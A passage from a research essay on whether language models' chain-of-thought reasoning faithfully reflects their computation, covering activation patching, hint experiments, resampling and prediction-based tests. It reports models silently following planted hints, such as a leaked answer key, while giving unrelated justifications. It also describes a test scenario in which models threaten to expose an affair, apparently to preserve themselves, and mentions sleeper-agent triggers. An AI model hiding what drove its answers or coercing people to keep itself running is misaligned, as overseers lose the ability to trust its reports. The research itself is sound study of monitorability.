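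To test whether the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues copied the activations at the dots from a run on one system of equations into a run on a second system with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The first system's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th among the model's candidates. The model's answer changed in about a third of cases, but it switched to the first system's answer in only 6.4%. Only the activations at the dots had been altered, so an observer could not have learned from the text why the answer changed.

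This doesn't contradict Levy and colleagues, since software could recompute those activations from the question and the dots. But it shows that a reader may learn little from a text that fully determines the rest of the computation.

### What 2026 models can do without writing

If written steps matter only when a model can't manage without them, it helps to know how much current models can do without them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, either directly after the question or after a fixed sequence of filler tokens counting from 1 to 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

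| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

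GPT-5.5 could do a long multiplication of this size without writing out the steps, though it might still use them if it wrote them. Qwen3-235B would often need to write them out. So whether a problem is too long to solve without writing depends on the model, and written steps that one model needs can be optional for its successor.

These figures need some caution because Baherwani and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning through an online service and could not control how each company ran its model. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, they also couldn't write the start of the reply themselves, and they warn that this may have skewed those results. Even a direct answer of seven or eight digits usually takes several tokens, and so more than one forward pass. Results on two kinds of arithmetic are also weak evidence of how much a model can do unaided on a legal or medical question.

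Filler tokens don't always help by allowing hidden reasoning, either. In one test on Qwen3-235B, filler improved multiplication even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question. The model can't have been working on the problem at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way.

### One chain out of many

Software picks each token partly at random, so the same model can write a different chain of thought each time it gets the same question. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant, using eight prompts they picked because its answers varied. Over 100 runs of each prompt, it said yes 46.3% of the time on average. The chain from a single run would explain one of those decisions without showing that the next run might reach the opposite one.

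Macar and colleagues therefore study the distribution of chains that a model could write. They keep the part of a chain before a given sentence, have the model write the rest 100 times, and compare the outcomes with those from runs that keep the sentence. They measure the sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of outcomes, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they become more different. With two possible outcomes, a shift in the probability of one from 50% to 46% gives a divergence of about 0.003.

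They applied this to a test scenario in which models sometimes threaten to expose a person's affair, apparently to preserve themselves. Removing a sentence once often had little effect because the model wrote something similar later, which is a textual counterpart of self-repair. So they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the chain. Sentences that prioritized the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and mattered more.

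This is good evidence that the sentences about survival had little effect on the model's choice. It is weaker evidence that self-preservation had little effect, because whatever produced those sentences could still influence the choice without appearing in the text.

Macar and colleagues also found that replacement sentences had more effect when the model itself had produced them. When they inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the text around the insertion showed no effect in 24.5% of cases. With sentences the model had produced at that point, this fell to 11.4%, and the outcomes changed more. In the experiments with inserted mistakes, a model may therefore ignore a corrupted step partly because it would never have written it, in which case those experiments underestimate how much models use their own steps. Jia and Mu found that continuations ending in a wrong answer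 took up more of the inserted wording, but this doesn't explain why the others ignored it.

Whether a model's reasoning process is the chain it wrote or the distribution of chains it could have written depends on what someone wants explained. Suppose a model adds the eight numbers in pairs on 70% of runs and from left to right on the other 30%, and gets 492 each time. "It added them in pairs" would be true of some runs but false as a general account of how the model adds such lists. Someone asking why a job applicant was rejected needs the chain from the run that led to the rejection, while checking whether the model treats applicants fairly requires the distribution.

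A claim about a model's reasoning therefore has to state whether it covers one run or many, as well as its level of description. Once it does, there is a fact for it to match. The process is determinate even though sampling is random, because after a run we know which tokens the software picked. Randomness only limits how far back an explanation can go. If the software picked "However" instead of "So" and this changed the rest of the run, the network's computation accounts for why both words were likely, but a random number determined which one was picked.

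### What the written steps put in order

Brauer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that writing changes the computation. They compared what happens inside DeepSeek V3 when it solves systems of equations with no text before the answer, with 25 dots before it, and with written steps. For example, if *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, what is 3*da* − 79? The solution goes through the values 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164.

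With no text, the values appeared in successive layers at the position where the model gave its answer. With dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the point where the model wrote it, so the written steps did impose a sequence on the computation, one value at a time. This comparison uses averaged pictures from one task, with examples that fixed the format of the steps. Brauer and colleagues don't claim that the model used different algorithms.

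On other questions, a model can compute its answer before the text gives it. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations long before the written reasoning revealed it. The steps that followed may have been true and in a sensible order, but the answer probably didn't depend on them.

A chain of thought therefore supplies a single sequence of steps when the model needs the written results to reach its answer and later tokens use them with their ordinary meaning. The sequence belongs to the computation across forward passes in that one run. If the model that added eight numbers needed its pair sums, "it got 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then 492" is a faithful explanation at the level of intermediate results. Levy and colleagues go too far when they say without qualification that reasoning tokens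 are not a faithful explanation. Their Catalan programs show that printed results leave out the computation behind them, but an explanation at this level can leave it out and still be true. The program that adds 10 shows that a model could use tokens with a different meaning than a reader would give them, but not that this happens in every chain. Explaining how the model got 181 would still require looking inside the forward pass, where there may again be several pathways.

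## Can a stated reason be false if there is no single process?

To test whether Claude carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, researchers have to decide which activations would count as a carried digit. It is much easier to test whether the answer depended on the 6 in 36. Researchers can replace 36 with 37, run the model again and check whether the answer changes from 95 to 96. This test doesn't require an alignment map or a choice between algorithms.

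The result also holds under every accurate description of the network. One person might describe a network as carrying digits and another as combining a rough size with a last digit, but both descriptions have to match the network's outputs, so they predict the same outputs when the input changes. Under Sutter and colleagues' theorem, a network can count as running a huge range of algorithms, but only ones that give the same answers as the network.

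A stated reason can be false even if a network runs several processes at once or nobody can single one out. Suppose a model answers A to a chemistry question, but answers C if the prompt also mentions a professor who thinks the answer is C. The model defends C with an argument from chemistry and says the professor's opinion made no difference. The claim about the professor is false, however the network works inside. The chemical argument may describe part of what happened, but it is incomplete, because a procedure that ignored the professor would give the same answer to both prompts.

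### Planting a hint

Barez and colleagues describe one of many such experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the order of the options, and it gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

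In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to exam questions and tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version with 12 models whose weights are public. For each of 498 questions, Young picked one wrong answer and used six kinds of hint that pointed to it. A hint counted as influencing the model if the model switched to the hinted answer. One kind only reordered the options and rarely worked. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

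| What the hint claimed | Changed answers | Relied on openly, by the judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
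| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method searches the reasoning for phrases that point to the hint, such as a reference to the professor, and passes only the unclear cases to three other judges. It therefore counts many passages that merely mention the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, which contradicts Young's conclusion that the ranking of models is stable across the two.

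How often a model mentions a hint also depends on the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention hints much more often than other models do. Barez and colleagues give its figures as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues found 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and Young found 74.8%. Young attributes the gap between those two results partly to the more explicit hints and more generous judge in Young's study. All three studies found cases where a hint changed the answer but the reasoning left the hint out, though none of the three rates can be taken as DeepSeek-R1's overall faithfulness.

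### Did the hint really change the answer?

A changed answer is imperfect evidence that the model used the hint, because any extra text in a prompt might change the answer of a model that was already unsure. If the model switches at random to one of three wrong options, it will pick the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, hinting at a wrong answer, and asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice. A model that has to produce its own answer is unlikely to give the hinted one by chance.

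The same comparison works for a sentence in the model's own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes 2026 experiments that insert a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein, and giving a reason. Some reasons are mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, and others are extreme, such as a hatred of humans. One can compare the outputs with and without the sentence, then check whether the model discloses it.

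In a newer study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions of opinion rather than exam questions. One example was how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The questions came with signs of the user's own views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. These signs were either a plain summary of the views or raw material from which the model had to infer them.

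Gema and colleagues count a chain as open only if it states the decision to tailor the answer, because a chain can mention the user's opinion once and then argue for it without ever recording that decision. They then calculate

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the view × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision).

If half the answers follow the user's view and the reasoning states the decision to do so in 60% of those, the silent adoption rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. In all 15 models, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the view came from a tool than when the same wording came from the user. The location of a cue therefore affects how often a model reports acting on it. Asking models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four.

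The evidence that the cue caused any particular answer is weaker here. Each question has two sides, so an answer that took a side for an unrelated reason would match the user's view about half the time. Across the conditions, 43% to 58% of answers matched. The researchers did exclude cases where the model had already taken a firm position without the cue.

### What hint tests leave open

If a model's written reasoning omits a hint that affected its answer, the reasoning is incomplete, but the written steps may still have contributed to the answer. A high rate of mentioning hints is also weak evidence about the rest of the text. As Barez and colleagues point out, the other steps may have played no part in the answer, and the reasoning may omit influences other than the planted hints.

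Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add that tests using hints detect only one problem, in which the model writes a justification for an answer it had already settled on. Reasoning can also fail to describe the computation it supports, or carry hidden information in its choice of words. Researchers have to corrupt or paraphrase the steps to detect these problems. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests. They also note that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than that of an earlier model.

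### Steps that carry a hint without naming it

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have read too much into omitted hints. They reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. They then replaced the reasoning that omitted the hint with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and about 60% of the time in one, so reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can still affect the answer.

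They also measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the written steps. Call the steps that the model writes without the hint "old" and those it writes with the hint "new", where the new steps don't name the hint. Then, for the probability of the hinted answer,

direct effect = P(hint, old steps) − P(no hint, old steps)

indirect effect = P(no hint, new steps) − P(no hint, old steps).

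Suppose the probability is 10% with the old steps and no hint. If adding the hint raises it to 25%, the direct effect is 15 points. If swapping in the new steps instead raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. In the experiments with the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was positive for every model and set of questions. When the answer appeared in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger.

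This is good evidence that such reasoning can affect the answer, but the reasoning may still be incomplete. If the hint led the model to write an argument for C, and the argument then led it to answer C, the reasoning includes a real cause of the answer but omits what caused the argument. A reader will probably think the chemistry did. In this case, it is true that the steps contributed to the answer, but false that they don't depend on the professor's hint. Both claims can be tested without choosing one algorithm as the model's true process.

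Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that models omit hints for lack of space. To test this, they sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance with 16 chains was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but below 0.5 for the other two small models. For the other hints, it barely rose with more chains.

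They interpret the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting, since chains that were only occasionally faithful would in their view produce a different pattern. But the chance of at least one mention grows with *k* whatever the cause. If each chain mentions the hint with probability *p*, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

so a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of chains reaches 0.89 at *k* = 16. A hint that it almost never mentions gives a nearly flat line. The curves therefore show that Gemma can mention the professor, but someone who reads a single chain will usually not find out. Chen and colleagues also found that the chains that omitted a hint tended to be *longer*, which counts against a shortage of space, at least in models trained to reason at length.

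Zaman and Srivastava raise the possibility that a model uses several pathways, only one of which draws on the hint, and writes about one of the others. The written reasoning then describes a real pathway, but if removing the hint changes the answer, the other pathways were not enough to produce the original answer. A model that wrote "I used the chemistry" would be right about that, but wrong if it claimed the chemistry was enough.

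### Must an explanation list every influence?

The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that a difficult decision can depend on a huge number of factors, which would take an enormous number of words to write down. People leave factors out when they explain themselves, so it is unclear why anyone should expect more of a language model. The essay also argues that written reasoning can be accurate even if the answer depends on other things too, for example if one internal process produced both the reasoning and the answer.

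Hint experiments test whether an explanation mentions one factor that changed the answer, which takes only a few words. The explanation doesn't need to list every influence. As the objection says, no text could do that, since every word of a question can affect the answer, and nobody wants an explanation that mentions them all.

The experiments can't determine what an explanation ought to mention, because that depends on what the reader assumes. A reader already assumes that the model used the question, but probably not that it copied the answer from a grader's key, so an explanation can leave out the question without misleading the reader, but it can't leave out the key. Whether the key changed the answer doesn't depend on the reader.

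The essay is more convincing about tests that insert mistakes into a model's reasoning. It compares the model to someone whose voice a machine has taken over, and who must either contradict "their own" words or repeat a falsehood. Hint experiments mostly avoid this problem because the model writes all the reasoning itself. The essay's author later added a note that its account of Turpin and colleagues' experiment was mistaken, but kept the general conclusion.

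### Is there a unique set of causes?

Another argument made in online discussions is that faithfulness has a definite target. An answer may have many plausible explanations, but a given causal model determines a unique set of factors that influenced the answer. A faithful explanation would identify exactly that set.

However, someone has to specify the causal model, including its variables. One researcher might treat the professor's hint as a single variable and list it as a cause. Another might separate the professor's authority from the suggested letter, C, find that the network picks C even when a stranger suggests it, and list only the letter as a cause. When the variables are inside the network, choosing them means choosing a level of description.

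Even then, the set of causes may not be unique. Suppose a prompt contains both the professor's opinion and metadata that lists C as the answer, and the model answers A with neither hint and C with either or both. This is overdetermination, as with two routes inside a network. Removing either hint alone leaves the answer at C, which suggests that neither mattered. Removing a hint when the other is already absent changes the answer to A, which suggests that both did. The set of causes therefore depends on how one defines a cause. One can fix the definition too, but the set is then unique partly because of choices people made.

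The results of the four runs don't depend on any of these choices. "Either hint would have been enough" is true under both definitions. The four runs can't show which hint the network used when both were present. Finding that out requires examining the network's internal computation.

A claim about an input also involves choices. The tester has to say what replaces the hint, since removing it and pointing it at a different answer are different tests. If the software picks tokens at random, the tester also has to ask how much the hint changed the probability of C. But anyone can state these choices in a sentence, and they are about the question, not the network's internals.

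Claims that nothing else mattered, such as "I relied only on the chemistry", are harder to check. A single hint that changes the answer refutes such a claim, but hints that leave the answer unchanged can't prove it, because nobody can test every possible influence. "This was my reasoning" is even harder to check, because it can suggest that one complete process exists and that the text describes it.

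| Statement | Status | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor's hint changed my answer" | Testable without choosing an algorithm | Run the prompt without the hint |
| "Either hint would have been enough" | Testable without choosing an algorithm | Run the prompt with each hint alone, and with neither |
| "I carried the 1" | Needs a stated level | Look for a carried digit, using a stated type of map and range of sums |
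| "I used the professor's hint, not the metadata", when either was enough | Needs a stated level | Trace and change the pathways from each hint |
| "This was my reasoning" | Assumes too much | Nothing, until the speaker says which steps, at which level, and whether the list is complete |

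## Is it enough that an explanation predicts what the model will do?

To check whether Claude carried the 1, researchers have to choose a level of description and look inside the network. Most readers of a model's explanations can't do that, and they often want something simpler. A doctor who asks why a model predicts that a patient has heart disease may mainly want to know what it would predict for the next patient.

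One possible behavioural standard is that an explanation is good if someone who has it predicts the model's answers to new inputs better than someone who doesn't. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability, because the new inputs are usually altered versions of the original one. The standard doesn't require the network to have a single reasoning process, since it only tests predictions of the model's answers.

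### Can people predict a model better with an explanation?

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tests of this kind in 2017. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reported the first experiments to isolate what the explanation adds. The experiments used two small neural networks, one that predicted whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

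In the counterfactual version of the test, students saw an input, the network's output and a slightly altered input, and predicted the network's output for the altered one. They then repeated the predictions with an explanation of the original output. Hase and Bansal chose examples on which the network was wrong as often as it was right, so students couldn't do well just by giving the correct answer.

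Few of the five explanation methods the researchers tested clearly helped students predict the model's output. LIME's linear equations raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 points, from about 71%. A method that compares the input with a typical example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, from 63%. Most other effects were too small to detect with a margin of error of around 10 points. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but the researchers found no sign that these ratings predicted whether a student's next prediction would be right.

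### What an explanation commits a model to

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations that language models write about their own answers. (Their lead author also led the later hint experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.) They test one explanation as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and collect its answer and explanation.
2. Have a language model write related questions that the explanation seems to settle.
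3. Have a judge infer, from the explanation, what the model should answer to each of them. If the explanation doesn't settle a question, drop it.
4. Put the remaining questions to the model and compare its answers with the judge's inferences.

For example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, it gave the opposite answer.

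The results give two scores:

precision = questions the model answers as the judge inferred ÷ questions the explanation settles

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

One of their measures of similarity is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words such as "can".

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The related questions ask whether sparrows, owls, penguins and ostriches can fly, and the judge infers "yes" each time. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and owls but "no" for penguins and ostriches, the judge is right on two of four questions, so precision is 50%. Any two of these questions share one word, "fly", out of three, so generality is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

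If the model had explained only that eagles can fly, the related questions might have been "Can bald eagles fly?" and "Can golden eagles fly?" Correctly inferring the model's answers to both would give a precision of 100%, but the questions share three of their four words, so generality would be low. If only precision were measured, a model could score well with explanations that apply to a narrow range of questions.

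Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was between 77% and 84%, where guessing would give about 50%. When the models had to choose which of two replies people preferred, precision was between 85% and 93%. Explanations written before the answer did about as well as those written after it, although only explanations written before could have influenced the answer.

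Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility, with a correlation of 0.012, compared with 0.388 between different people's plausibility ratings. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make them more predictive.

The procedure can detect bad explanations. When the researchers forced a model to justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But human judges agreed only moderately about what an explanation implied. Precision also has no baseline, so if a judge could have guessed 80% of the answers without any explanation, a precision of 80% wouldn't show that the explanation was informative.

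### How much do explanations add for newer models?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supplies the baseline. It measures a predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation, and divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest at the start of 2026. Each model made yes-or-no judgements about profiles in seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit, and explained each judgement. The researchers paired each profile with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, so the second profile was realistic. Five other language models then predicted the original model's answer for the second profile.

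Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the predictors' accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, a normalised gain of 28% (7.4 of a possible 26.0 points). The average gain was positive for every model, ranging from 11% for the smallest model to 37%. But on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, the gain was only 6%, and for Gemma 3 12B it was −30%, which means that its explanations misled the predictors. Across all the datasets, between 5% and 15% of a model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

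To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

The researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The difference is consistent, but around nine-tenths of the gain came from explanations by models that could not have had such knowledge. The rest may not require introspection either. A model that gives cholesterol a lot of weight will probably do so both when diagnosing a patient and when explaining the diagnosis, even if the explanation doesn't draw on what happened during the diagnosis.

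Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations also reduced this bias by a third to a half, so some of the gain may have come from learning that the model's answers were stable rather than learning its reasons.

Results with human readers are weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Explanations could do harm if they make people much more confident but barely more accurate.

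The effect also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Accuracy fell by 2 points on alterations written by GPT-3.5 and rose by 6 points on alterations that added background facts. One participant switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because the explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant took this to mean the model would call police work dangerous.

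### Predicting the mistakes on 36 + 59

If a model gets every sum right, anyone who can add can predict its answers without an explanation. Prediction accuracy without the explanation is already 100%, so the normalised gain is 0 ÷ 0. The explanations "it carries the 1" and "it estimates the size and works out the last digit" both predict 95 for 36 + 59, along with every other correct answer, so only mistakes can distinguish them.

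Someone who adds 36 + 59 by carrying digits may forget the carry and get 85. This mistake makes the answer 10 too low, and it can happen only when there is something to carry. The estimating method picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate, so it gets this sum right if the estimate falls between 90 and 100. An estimate of 88 would give 85, and an estimate of 101 would give 105. These errors can go in either direction, and they can happen on sums without a carry.

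| Mistake | "It carries the 1" | "It estimates the size and works out the last digit" |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 85 | It forgot the carry | The estimate was below 90 |
| 36 + 59 = 105 | It would have to carry a 2 | The estimate was above 100 |
| 36 + 59 = 94 | It added 6 and 9 wrongly | It got the last digit wrong |
| 42 + 17 = 49 | There was no carry to forget | The estimate was below 54 |

An answer of 85 is poor evidence for either explanation, but frequent answers that are off by 10 on sums like 42 + 17, which need no carry, would count against the carrying explanation. These predictions depend on what the reader assumes about typical errors, because neither explanation covers how its steps might fail.

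### Training models to write predictive reasoning

If researchers can measure how well a model's reasoning predicts its behaviour, they can also train the model to make its reasoning more predictive. Hase and Potts (2026) did this with models of up to 235 billion parameters in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

In one version, they added a hint to a question, such as the user's opinion about the answer. Another language model, the simulator, read the model's reasoning for this question and predicted what the model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the model under training had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning, stating the hint's influence, so that the simulator would predict correctly. Training then made the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely. The procedure discourages a model from hiding that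 it follows hints, but not from following them.

To measure the result, Hase and Potts combined two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers the simulator detects × share of uninfluenced answers it leaves alone).

A simulator would score 0 if it flagged a hint every time or never. Across four sets of questions, training raised the score for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, by 31 to 48 points. The score of a simulator given only the answers stayed about the same, so the improvement came from the reasoning. On one set, the simulator's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. Instructing a model without this training to reason faithfully helped much less.

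In one example, the model was asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed, and its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but not its influence on the answer. After training, the model argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adopt the user's view anyway, and gave the same answer.

The other version used ordinary altered questions, such as the same question about a different object, and the improvement was only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, the reasoning became somewhat more informative. On the other two, the model's answers became easier to predict even for a simulator that never saw the reasoning. Training on hints didn't improve performance on ordinary questions, and training on ordinary questions didn't improve performance on hints. Training on hints also worked poorly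 for hints against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect, where the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

These models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence, which is valuable, but not to describe their reasoning in general. Training on the test also makes it less informative. A high score afterwards shows that the training worked for this type of question, so researchers need different evidence to judge the rest of the text.

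### A skilled predictor may not need the explanation

An explanation can be true and still add little for a reader who would have predicted the model's behaviour correctly without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker predictors by 11 to 12 points, but raised that of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by only about 5. The weaker predictors also gained more as a share of the possible improvement, about a third compared with about a quarter for the stronger ones. Hong and Roth likewise found average gains of about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one when language models did the predicting.

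One reply is to ask harder questions. From their ordinary altered questions, Hase and Potts kept only those on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. The simulator's own answer would then mislead it, so it had to rely on the model's reasoning. But questions chosen this way are unrepresentative, so the score no longer measures how much an explanation helps in everyday use.

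Another reply is to accept that the standard depends on the reader. This is reasonable for usefulness, because an explanation can help a beginner more than an expert, but not for faithfulness, because an explanation doesn't become less true when a cleverer person reads it. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that a network's weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, though no person could use them to predict its answers.

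### A consistent story need not be true

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that every test that alters a model's inputs and compares its outputs measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Self-consistency is whether the outputs fit together. A network might produce its answers and its explanations through different pathways, perhaps with no weights in common, and the two could still agree. For example, Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits every sum it gets right, although the tracing found no carry.

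Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results for the same models and data. They then proposed a measure that doesn't alter the input. It estimates how much each word of the question contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and checks whether the two patterns match. If the answer to "3! equals what?" depended mostly on the "3" and the explanation mostly on the exclamation mark, the match would be poor. They think this measure gets closer to the model's workings, but still consider it a measure of self-consistency. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) also found that the results of such checks depend heavily on the model and the task.

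Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness, so on their view the tests can at least expose false explanations. That claim is slightly too strong, because a model can use different methods on similar questions. GPT-4 may have reasoned from Moroccan eating habits when asked about the BLT, then answered the pork belly question from some other piece of knowledge. The first explanation would then be true of the first answer, even though it led readers to predict the second one wrongly.

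A reader can also predict wrongly by assuming that the model shares their knowledge. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader infers that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks, but the model may not believe that pigs are omnivores.

Chance is another source of wrong predictions. A model's answers and explanations vary from run to run, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run isn't enough to tell whether an explanation is faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated that a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

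Correct predictions do confirm part of what an explanation claims. "I would have said no if the patient were younger" is true if the model does say no about younger patients, whatever happened inside the network. Many explanations mainly list the features that mattered, and checking their predictions tests most of what they claim. But "I added 6 and 9 and carried the 1" also describes steps, which correct predictions don't confirm. Barez and colleagues expect a complete account of the causes to help people predict a model's behaviour, but an explanation can help people predict behaviour without being a complete account of its causes.

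### Rules that agree until someone tries the right input

Two rules can give the same answers on every input that anyone has tested and different answers elsewhere. GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. A rule of sparing the women fits both answers, while the stated rule fits only one. On the original dilemma alone, nobody could have told the two rules apart. (Two answers are too few to show that GPT-5.2 follows the second rule in general.)

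This case supports the behavioural standard as much as it counts against it, because a better choice of input exposed the problem. But wider testing may not be enough, because some differences are hard to find this way. Parcalabescu and Frank give the example of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. An explanation that leaves out the trigger could predict thousands of ordinary answers perfectly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concedes that its measure is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. It also acknowledges that it is unknown whether results from harmless settings carry over to models that have a reason to hide their reasoning.

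Other differences never affect the answers. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks do modular addition by different methods. Such differences don't matter for predicting answers, but they might matter a lot for repairing a network or knowing what it will do after further training.

Researchers can extend prediction to these cases by asking what an explanation implies about changes inside the network. They have to choose the test carefully. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, which fits the account in terms of size and last digit. But 98 also fits carrying, because 9 + 9 gives an 8 and a carried 1. Their case against carrying relies on the graph of features instead.

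A better test would replace the features for a number ending in 9 with those for a number ending in 0 and leave the estimate unchanged. The carrying account predicts 86, since 6 + 0 leaves nothing to carry. The other account predicts 96, the closest number to 92 that ends in 6. This still tests prediction, but it is no longer purely behavioural, because someone has to decide which activations represent the 9.

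## Do people have a single true reason behind the reasons they give?

People explain their decisions to one another without anyone checking what happened in their brains. If these explanations are often wrong about what caused a decision and people get by with them anyway, it may be unfair to expect more of a language model. The strength of this argument depends on how often people are wrong about their reasons and whether they have a single true reason at all.

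### Identical stockings

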